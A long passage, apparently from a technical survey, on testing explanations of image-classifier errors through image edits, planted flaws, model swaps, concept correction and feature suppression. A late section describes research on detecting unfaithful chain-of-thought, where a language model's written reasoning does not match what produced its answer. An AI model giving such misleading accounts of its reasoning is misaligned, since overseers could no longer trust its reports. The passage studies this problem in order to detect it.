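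Replacing the land behind the 20 missed waterbirds with water corrects all 20 of model A's answers and none of model B's. Making the birds large while leaving them on land corrects all 20 of model B's answers and none of model A's.

This assumes that the edits change only the background. Suppose an image editor adds the water but also enlarges 8 of the birds, because most of the waterbirds in its training data were large. Model B would then correct 8 answers, and the researcher might conclude that the model partly relies on the background.

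#### LANCE and its controls

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of editing. It captions an image, has a language model change one aspect of the caption, and edits the image to match. The change can affect the main subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture (for example, from a photo to a sculpture). In one example, a classifier recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but failed when schnauzers replaced them.

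The researchers tested four models on 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on context. For comparison, they also reconstructed each image without editing it and, separately, changed a random word in the caption.

| Model | Original | Reconstructed | Random word changed | LANCE edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
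| ConvNext | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

The reconstructed images show that the editing software does little harm when it makes no edit. But this control can't detect side effects that appear only when the software does make an edit, and LANCE produced some. When the researchers changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the software also changed the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered the people's apparent race. If a classifier's answer changed after either edit, the occupation might not be the reason.

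An edit can also make the label wrong. In one case, the system replaced a typewriter with a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar". Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited images and judged the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. If the other 5% no longer showed the labelled object, they could account for up to 4 of the 5.9 points that ResNet-50 lost. Background edits had the largest effect on the models, but the participants rated them the least successful, partly because the editor sometimes changed the wrong region. Some of the effect may therefore come from poor edits.

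A failed edit can wrongly suggest that an attribute doesn't matter, because the model's answer stays the same. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) found that null-text inversion, which LANCE also uses, is very sensitive to wording. In edits meant to make a face older, the word "old" could fail where "aged" worked, while under another prompt the opposite happened.

#### Checking the edit

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images and explain their answers. The method finds a visual feature cited in the explanation, edits it in the image, checks the edit, and then asks the model again. For example, one model explained its answer by citing the strings of a racket. When the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings.

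To check an edit, the software outlines the target object and compares the original and edited images pixel by pixel. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline change and fewer than 30% of those outside it do. The software excludes edits that fail twice. Two people judged 128 of the edits, and the automatic check agreed with them in 90% and 95% of cases. The 30% limit still allows large changes to the surroundings, and even a small unintended change could matter if it affects something the model relies on.

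On 300 image-question pairs, the six models scored between 0.44 and 0.60, where 1 means that both the new answer and the new explanation always fit the edited image. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at about 0.60, but its score fell to 0.53 when GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3 for extracting the features and judging the answers. Small differences between models may therefore depend on the judge.

Ding and colleagues don't treat passing the test as proof that an explanation describes what happens inside the model. They also accept an unchanged answer if other evidence still supports it. For example, a model can reasonably recognise a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, so it should still call it a car when the headlights are removed.

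A useful control for slice descriptions would be a sham edit of similar size, such as replacing the land behind a bird with different land. If model A corrects its answer when the new background is water but not when it is more land, replacing the background can't by itself explain the correction. Repeating the edit with different software would also help, since two programs are less likely to introduce the same side effect.

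### When one change is not enough

A model may have more than one sufficient reason for an error, in which case removing one of them changes nothing. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, study this problem with a simulated car that crashes on a track full of obstacles. They define two kinds of explanation:

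- A *sufficient explanation* is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track.
- A *necessary explanation* is a smallest set of obstacles whose removal from the full track prevents that crash.

"Smallest" here means that no obstacle in the set is superfluous. In the paper's example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6, so removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it. Removing both 1 and 3 does, although those two can't cause the crash alone. An engineer needs a sufficient explanation to get more examples of the crash and a necessary explanation to prevent it.

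The same distinction applies to image classifiers. Two more models, C and D, could make the same predictions as A and B on the original 200 photographs. Model C predicts "waterbird" only if the bird is large and on water, and model D predicts it if either is true. The table shows what happens when a researcher edits the photographs of the 20 missed waterbirds and the 80 that every model recognises.

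| Model | Errors repaired by adding water | By enlarging the bird | By both | Correct answers lost by removing water | By shrinking the bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (water) | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| B (large) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| C (both) | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| D (either) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Either being on land or being small is enough to make model C fail, so changing only one of them doesn't fix the error. A researcher who changed one attribute at a time in misclassified images might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Editing only correctly classified images would be just as misleading about model D. LANCE mostly tests whether edits make correct answers wrong, so it is better suited to finding what a model depends on than to explaining a particular error.

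Yaacov and colleagues also rule out a trivial solution. In their experiments, the algorithm can't remove the obstacle that the car hit, because that would prevent the crash without explaining why the car steered into it. Similarly, replacing a missed bird with a completely different, typical waterbird might fix the error but would reveal little about its cause.

Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, because 19 obstacles give 524,288 possible sets to remove. The researchers' algorithm tries random removals first, then concentrates on obstacles that belonged to small successful sets. On every track, it needed fewer simulations than a systematic search. On one narrow track with 19 obstacles, it needed an average of 2,305 simulations, compared with 3,169 for the systematic search.

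They then used the necessary explanations to look for a similar scene in which the car would avoid the original crash. In the simpler of two simulators, random search also succeeded every time with 400 simulations, but it usually changed the scene more. In the more realistic simulator, their method had the highest success rate. However, the definition of a necessary explanation only requires the car to avoid the original crash, so the car may still hit something else. Similarly, editing an image can change a classifier's answer from one wrong label to another, so a test on a classifier with many classes should check whether the new label is correct.

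### Planting a known cause

Editing inputs can test one explanation of one model. To evaluate a method that produces explanations, researchers need models whose errors have a known cause. They can train a model to rely on a chosen attribute, confirm with edited inputs that it does, and check whether the method names that attribute rather than a different one.

The confirmation is essential because Plumb and colleagues found that training doesn't always produce the intended flaw. Models A and B both do badly on waterbirds on land, so worse performance on the planted group isn't enough to confirm the flaw.

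*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) avoids the uncertainty by building the reliance directly into the model instead of instilling it through training. Each of its 130 test models combines an object detector with an attribute detector. For example, a bird model that relies on beaches returns the bird detector's normal score if the attribute detector finds a beach, and multiplies that score by a factor between 0 and 1 if it doesn't. The models cover 18 types of reliance, including colour, material, background and the apparent gender of a person wearing a suit.

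The method tested is a language model agent that proposes an attribute, generates and edits images to investigate it, and settles on an explanation. The agent then generates two sets of images, one with the attribute and one without. If the explanation is right, the first set should get higher scores. If the scores are too similar, the agent revises its explanation and starts again. In one case, it changed its explanation for a teddy bear detector from "educational settings" to direct interaction with a child. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and the explanations improved with each round.

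We know that these models rely on the planted attribute, except when the attribute detector makes a mistake. But the agent's success on them may not carry over to ordinary trained networks, which may combine many weak cues instead of relying on one separate detector. Li and colleagues also ran the agent on real models and report that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The crosswalk finding needs to be checked with more controlled edits, because generated pictures with and without a crosswalk may also differ in traffic, camera angle or how clearly the person is visible.

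A harder benchmark would include pairs of models like A and B, which fail on the same images for different reasons. A method that always answers "on land" would be right about half the models, but scoring by pair would show that it gets one model wrong in every pair.

#### Known causes of low confidence

Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, planted causes in images instead of models. They used two classifiers, one for terrain on a simulated moon and one for German speed limit signs. They took images with high "competency", an estimate of how likely the classifier is to be right, and lowered the competency by changing the brightness, contrast or saturation, adding noise, or pixelating the image. A sixth set of images contained unfamiliar content, such as astronauts or a speed limit missing from the training data. Each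 classifier had 100 images per cause.

The researchers asked Llama 3.2, a language model that accepts images, to explain the low competency. In some trials, they also gave it a counterfactual, a similar image with high competency. They generated counterfactuals in several ways, such as running the original through a network trained to reproduce normal images, which tends to remove unfamiliar features. The table shows the share of correct explanations, with ranges for three types of counterfactual.

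| Cause | Moon, original only | Moon, with counterfactual | Signs, original only | Signs, with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar content | 8% | 21–28% | 2% | 0–1% |
| Brightness | 1% | 7–10% | 4% | 12–21% |
| Contrast | 6% | 8–13% | 0% | 1–3% |
| Saturation | 1% | 7–14% | 0% | 11–14% |
| Noise | 6% | 73–82% | 10% | 64–74% |
| Pixelation | 91% | 77–87% | 98% | 81% |
| Average | 19% | 35–37% | 19% | 29–31% |

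The counterfactuals raised the share of correct explanations from about a fifth to about a third. Most of the gain came from noise. The starting point was also very low, close to the 17% that someone would score by answering "pixelation" every time.

Fine-tuning Llama on a few thousand images with correct explanations raised its accuracy to 98% for the moon and almost 100% for the signs, even without counterfactuals. This is less convincing as evidence of faithfulness, because with only the original image, Llama can learn to recognise noise without learning anything about the classifier. It might then give the same answer about a classifier that works well on noisy images. Adding noisy images that the classifier labels confidently would test for this.

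The study also shows that an edit can restore a model's confidence without removing the cause of the problem. One method of generating counterfactuals adjusted the pixels directly and raised the competency of 98% of the sign images above the threshold, but the changes were often hard to see, and the original brightness or noise usually remained. Pohland and Tomlin left this method out of the explanation trials. If an edit meant to test one attribute also made changes like these, an irrelevant attribute could look like the cause.

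### Retraining on the named attribute

A repair test adds training images chosen to correct the supposed cause of the errors, retrains the model, and measures the errors again. A control run should add the same number of other images from the same class and use the same training procedure. If the targeted images reduce errors no more than the others do, that is evidence against the explanation.

Improvement alone is weak evidence, because adding waterbirds of any kind might make a model more likely to answer "waterbird". The choice of targeted images also matters, since small waterbirds on land could help both A and B. A better test would add large waterbirds on land to one training set and small waterbirds on water to another. The first set should mainly help model A, and the second should mainly help model B.

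Each set needs several training runs, since random differences between runs can also change the number of errors. A failed repair doesn't clearly disprove an explanation. The new images may have been too few to outweigh the old correlation, or the retrained model may have learned a different rule that fails on the same birds. The researcher should also check performance on other groups, since acting on a wrong hypothesis may make it worse, as Johnson and colleagues warn.

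The repairs by Zhang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, don't isolate the named attribute in this way.

A small study by Ding and colleagues shows why researchers might repair a model by training it on edited images. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B how many axles vehicles had in 48 driving images. It answered correctly 69.0% of the time on the original images but only 34.5% after the researchers edited the axles. Its initial training loss was also four times as high on the edited images, so the model had more to learn from them. After fine-tuning, its attention maps appeared to focus more closely on the axles. But the researchers did not repeat their consistency test on the retrained model, and they say a larger controlled study is needed to establish whether its explanations became more faithful.

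## Which tests work by changing the model?

Researchers can also change the model while keeping the images and training data the same. Replacing the model with another shows whether a slice discovery method's results depend on how the model works. Altering values inside the original model can show whether a particular explanation is right.

### Swapping one model for another

In a model-swap test, a researcher gives the method two models that make the same predictions for different reasons and checks whether the explanations differ. For example, model A classifies birds by background and model B by size, but they make the same predictions on the original 200 photographs. Domino cannot pass this test because it uses only the predicted labels, which are the same for both models.

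Two real networks rarely predict the same label for every image, but the researcher can limit the method to the images where they do. The researcher can also edit some inputs beforehand to confirm that the two networks rely on different attributes.

A difference between the explanations isn't enough for a pass. Explanations can also vary between runs on one model, or between networks that follow the same rule. The researcher therefore needs a third model, A′, which follows A's rule but has different weights. If E(A) is the explanation of model A's errors and d measures how far apart two explanations are, a good method should satisfy

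d(E(A), E(B)) > d(E(A), E(A′)).

The explanations also have to be correct. A method that attributed A's errors to size and B's to the background would satisfy the inequality, but both explanations would be wrong.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a cruder swap to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a prediction. In one test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and checked whether the maps changed. In another, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

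Randomising the model's layers substantially changed simple gradient maps and GradCAM maps, as it should. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however many layers were randomised. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

A person looking at the maps could easily mistake a misleading one for a sensible explanation. With Integrated Gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomised, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones, and the rank correlation between the two sets fell to about zero.

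A method that fails these checks is useless for debugging, but passing them means little for a slice discovery method. A network with random weights makes different predictions from the trained one, and so does a network trained on shuffled labels, which does no better than guessing on test images. Domino's slices would change in both cases, so it would pass even though it can't distinguish A from B. Randomisation shows whether an explanation depends on the model at all, but testing whether it depends on anything beyond the predictions requires swapping in a different model that makes the same predictions.

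The outcome can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained several objects, and trained one network to identify a digit and another to identify a shape in the same pictures. Guided BackProp passed this version of the test because its maps highlighted whichever object determined the label. This is closer to the case of A and B, since the two networks use different parts of the same picture, but here their answers also differ.

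### Looking for a flaw nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared explanations of models with and without a planted flaw. They planted the flaw by adding a mark to every training image of one class, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty. To confirm that a model relied on the mark, they added it to test images that the model had assigned to other classes. If the model then assigned more than 85% of these images to the marked class, they called it "spurious". A "normal" model had to reassign fewer than 10% for every mark they tested.

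The table gives their results for the hospital tag. Each number measures how similar two saliency maps look. By the team's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high.

| Maps compared | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Guided BackProp |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on a tagged image, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
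| Normal model on a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models on an untagged image | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps could highlight the tag if someone knew to supply a tagged image. The second row shows that they also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it, which would be a false alarm. When the planted flaw was a blurred background instead of a visible mark, all the methods performed poorly, even if the user knew what to look for.

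The team concludes from the third row that the maps don't reveal an unknown flaw. The numbers support this for Guided BackProp, whose maps were much the same for both models. The other three methods produced maps that were only weakly similar between the models. That difference wouldn't help an engineer who has only one model, because a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag.

This is a serious problem for explaining error slices, because the images in a slice often lack the feature that the model relies on. In the chest X-ray example, the X-rays of missed collapsed lungs show no drain, so a saliency map cannot highlight one. Testing whether the classifier relies on drains requires examining other X-rays that do show one.

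A user study provides more direct evidence. The team asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who hadn't been warned about spurious signals gave a spurious model a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions, and 3 when they saw saliency maps, concept-based explanations or influential training images. The explanations made them more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only those with concept-based explanations rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

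Influential training images, which InfEmbed is also based on, gave a median of 3 for both spurious and normal models. In the team's separate measurements, these images indicated the planted mark only if the user chose a test image that contained it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how far the negative conclusion extends. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the flaw is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. It also notes that researchers do not generally agree on how to evaluate such explanations.

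### Correcting the concepts

Concept bottleneck models allow a more precise test, because a researcher can overwrite a predicted concept and see whether the label changes. Suppose CB-SLICE explains a slice S with a set of keywords K. The researcher sets those concepts to their true values, leaves the others as the encoder predicted them, and runs the label predictor f again. The repair rate is

R(K) = share of the errors in S for which f(ĉ with K corrected) = y.

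Here ĉ stands for the predicted concepts and y for the true label. For the landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds, K would include "medium size".

Correcting any concept might help, so the result should be compared with correcting the same number of randomly chosen concepts. It is fairer to choose these from the concepts that the encoder got wrong on the same images than from all concepts. The bird models predict most of their concepts correctly, and in a model that rounds concepts to yes or no, "correcting" a concept that is already right does nothing. Concepts chosen from the full set would therefore repair almost no errors, and nearly any keyword would look good in comparison.

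The researcher should also set the keywords to their true values on images that the model already classifies correctly. If the label predictor has learned to rely on the encoder's mistakes, or on extra information in the encoder's probabilities, this change could make some of those classifications wrong.

The researcher can also run the test in reverse, by taking pictures of landbirds on water that the model classifies correctly and changing "medium size" from no to yes. If most of the answers become "waterbird", the size mistake is enough to cause the error in those pictures. If the same change has no effect on landbirds in forests, the error requires both the wrong size and the water.

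#### What it means if nothing changes

A repair rate of zero doesn't always refute the explanation. Konforti and colleagues distinguish slices caused by wrong concept predictions from slices in which the model correctly predicted a rare combination of concepts. The pairs of twos in their digit-adding task are the second kind. If the concepts are rounded, the repair rate on such a slice would be zero for every keyword, right or wrong, because the concept predictions are already correct.

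Correcting *all* the concepts at once separates the two kinds of error. If the model then gives the right label, the encoder's mistakes were necessary for the error. If the label is still wrong, the label predictor fails even with correct concepts. The training data may include too few examples of that combination of concepts, or the concept list may lack one needed to predict the label.

Suppose a slice contains 20 misclassified landbirds. Correcting "medium size" repairs 14, correcting one other wrong concept chosen at random repairs 3, and correcting every wrong concept repairs 17. In this invented example, the size mistake was necessary for most of the errors. The 3 errors that remain after every concept is corrected don't depend on the encoder's mistakes, so no keyword about a wrong concept can fully explain them.

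For those 3 birds, a researcher could change the correctly predicted concepts one at a time and see which changes alter the answer. To test whether the combination's rarity caused the errors, they would have to retrain the label predictor with more examples of it.

### Adding a concept to an ordinary network

A researcher can look for directions in an ordinary network's activations that correspond to concepts, even though the network has no list of concepts to correct. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) did this in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*. For each of 170 concepts, such as stripes, snow or blurriness, they collected 100 images with the concept and 100 without it, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations just before the output layer. They took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary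 as the concept's direction, cᵢ. They discarded two concepts whose classifiers were less than 70% accurate.

To explain an error, the method looks for a small combination of concepts that would correct it. If h holds the activations for the misclassified image, it chooses weights wᵢ that minimise

loss(h + Σ wᵢcᵢ) + α Σ |wᵢ| + β ‖w‖.

The first term rewards a correct prediction, and the others keep the weights small, with most at or near zero. The method can't add a concept the image already shows or remove one that is absent, and it limits each concept to the largest amount found in the example images. If a network mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog, a high weight for "stripes" means that adding stripes would make the network more likely to predict "zebra".

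Abid and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained with planted correlations, for example by showing dogs only in snow. They report that the method can identify the planted correlation from a single misclassified image.

Unlike clustering by activations, this method ignores attributes that the network encodes but doesn't use. For the 20 waterbirds that both models miss, it should therefore favour "water" for model A and "large" for model B.

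However, it may not do so if the directions are impure. Suppose that the example images of water mostly contain large birds. The direction the researcher calls "water" might then be

c = 0.8 · (water direction) + 0.6 · (size direction).

Model B ignores the first part but responds to the second, so adding "water" could correct its errors even though the model doesn't use the background. To prevent this, the example images need large and small birds in equal proportions both with and without water. As with a new sample of photographs, the researcher has to suspect that size matters before controlling for it.

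### Suppressing a feature

Sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to choose concepts in advance, because a person works out what each feature seems to represent after training. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses them to form an explanation and then test it.

The autoencoder converts the activations x into feature values f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from them. The reconstruction isn't perfect, so Stevens and colleagues save the difference, change one feature, reconstruct the activations again and add the difference back. If they set feature k to zero, the new activations are

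x′ = x − fₖdₖ,

where dₖ is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Adding the difference back ensures that the autoencoder's own mistakes can't change the prediction. The rest of the network then runs on x′.

In one example, a classifier built on CLIP recognised a blue jay. The most active feature on the bird's wing also responded to blue feathers in other images. When the team suppressed this feature, the classifier predicted Clark's nutcracker instead, a similar bird without blue plumage. In a second example, they suppressed a "sand" feature in a network that labels each part of a scene. The network then labelled the sandy areas "earth, ground" or "water", while the labels elsewhere stayed mostly the same.

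These are selected examples, and the paper relies mainly on qualitative evidence. To explain a slice, a researcher would have to suppress the feature in every misclassified image and count how many predictions become correct, then do the same with other active features. Suppression also works only if the model fails because of something present in the image. Suppressing a "water" feature might correct errors on landbirds on water, but model A misclassifies waterbirds on land because water is absent, so the researcher would have to add the feature instead.

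#### When suppression has no effect

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested eight features of a network that recognises aircraft, such as landing gear and cabin windows. For each feature, he took the 50 image patches that activated it most and either blurred the part of the picture around the patch or suppressed the feature throughout the image.

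| Change | Average fall in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the region around the feature | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same size | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature | 0.098 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature | 0.000 | 0% |

The regions clearly affected the network's output, but removing any one feature had almost no effect. Sharma suggests that the network spreads its evidence over several features and places. A researcher who suppressed only the landing-gear feature might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use landing gear. Suppressing groups of related features would be a better test.

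The random-feature control is also weak, because a randomly chosen feature will often be inactive in a given image, and suppressing an inactive feature changes nothing. A stricter control would suppress another feature that is equally active in the same image.

### Copying activations from another image

Activation patching uses activations from a comparison image instead of a direction that represents a concept. Researchers run the network on the comparison image, save some of its activations, and copy them into the run on the misclassified image. He and colleagues used this kind of patching to find the circuits in their small networks.

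For a waterbird that model A misses on land, a good comparison image would show the same bird on water. The effect of copying a set of activations is

restored share = (patched score − original score) / (comparison score − original score),

where each score measures the network's support for "waterbird". A value of 1 means that the copied activations account for the whole difference between the two images, and 0 means that they account for none of it. For model B, both images get the same score, so there is no difference to explain.

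Editing the background would be enough to show that model A uses it and model B doesn't. Patching can also show where in the network the background affects the answer, but only if a small set of activations restores most of the score, because copying everything in a layer that all the information passes through would automatically reproduce the comparison image's answer.

If the comparison image shows a different bird, the copied activations may carry information about size, beak and pose as well as water. The researcher should also copy activations from a picture of the same bird on different land, and copy the same number of randomly chosen activations. If the patch affects only a few of the slice's errors, the explanation applies only to those errors.

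All these methods can create combinations of activations that no real photograph would produce. A changed answer then shows what the network can respond to, but the pathway involved may not have caused the original error.

### How reliable are the features?

People usually label an autoencoder's feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, show that this can mislead, because a vision transformer mixes information from the whole image. One feature, which they call "despair", was most active on a patch of floor. They traced this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

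CaFE scores how much each input patch contributes to a feature's activation. To test the scores, the researchers started with a blank image and added patches in order of importance. The patches that CaFE ranked highest restored the feature's activation much better than the patches where the feature had been most active.

Han and colleagues examined 100 features in each layer by hand and found few mismatches before layer 9 and a peak of about 14% in layer 22. Most features were therefore active roughly where their cause was, but anyone who suppresses a "land" feature should first check that land is what activates it.

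Even a feature that changes the prediction may be mislabelled. If a feature responds to blue feathers, suppressing it doesn't show whether their colour or their texture matters. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) address this by turning the altered activations back into an image, so that a person can see what changed.

They also tested how well different kinds of evidence convey what a feature represents. GPT-5.6-Terra used the evidence to predict which of two similar images activated the feature more strongly, where guessing would be right half the time. With only written descriptions, it was right 59% to 63% of the time on two sets of bird images and one of car images. Example images with high and low activation raised its accuracy to between 68% and 73%, and the reconstructed images added another one to two points. On everyday photographs from ImageNet,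 the reconstructions made little difference. A short written label can therefore describe a feature poorly, at least when the differences between images are subtle.

Language models often both write and score these labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *DECODE* that this can leave mistakes undetected. When a label gets a low score, the feature may respond to unrelated things, or the language model may have missed what the feature's examples have in common. The researchers developed a tool that helps people tell these cases apart.

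The features may not reflect the network's computation at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines, and the same comparison would be useful for an error slice. If moving the activations by the same distance in a random direction repairs as many errors as suppressing the "water" feature, the repair is no evidence that water caused the errors.

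*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises related doubts about steering (changing a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature). Changing one feature may affect several behaviours, and the same change may work on some inputs but not others. Several features may also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which one is the cause.

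In one example from Lee and colleagues, a feature made a language model refuse requests. Researchers had found it using text formatted as chats, but it didn't work the same way on ordinary web text. A feature found in everyday photographs might likewise mean something else in the unusual images that make up an error slice. Lee and colleagues conclude that anyone making a claim about a feature should predict the effect of an intervention and specify what result would prove the claim wrong. For an error slice, this means using some of the errors to choose the feature and the rest to test it.

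### Written reasoning in language models

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering present a similar problem, because the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect mismatches by comparing the two.

CIE-Scorer selects a few important words in each sentence of a model's written reasoning and traces which internal features contributed to them. It builds one graph from these traces and another from the model's representations of the sentences, then measures the distance between the graphs. A large distance suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful.

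On four sets of questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, the method classified 69% to 78% of the written reasoning correctly. A language model that judged only the text was right 53% to 74% of the time, and methods that altered the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed were right 35% to 72% of the time. Internal evidence therefore seems to help, though the method still makes many mistakes.

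People assigned the labels for this test by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as reasoning that justifies an answer already chosen. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with human judgments, and nobody knows for certain what the model computed. Shen and colleagues also trained the detector on such labels, so it may have learned to recognise whatever tends to accompany them. The detector transferred poorly to and from mathematical questions. The tracing runs on a simplified replacement for parts of the model, and this replacement may not work exactly as the original does.

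### Matching tests to claims

The table assumes that each test includes the controls described above.

| Test | Claim that a positive result can support |
|---|---|
| Randomising the weights or training labels | The explanation depends on the trained model, though perhaps only on its predictions |
| Swapping models with matched predictions | The method responds to differences in how models work |
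| Swapping models whose causes of error are known | The method names the right cause for these models |
| Correcting wrong concepts | Mistakes about these concepts were necessary for a measured share of the errors |
| Changing a correctly predicted concept | The label predictor's answer depends on this concept |
| Adding a concept direction | A change in this direction would correct the error; the example images must isolate the concept to justify its name |
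| Suppressing a feature | The prediction depends on this feature, whatever its label |
| Copying activations | These activations carry the difference between the misclassified image and the comparison image |
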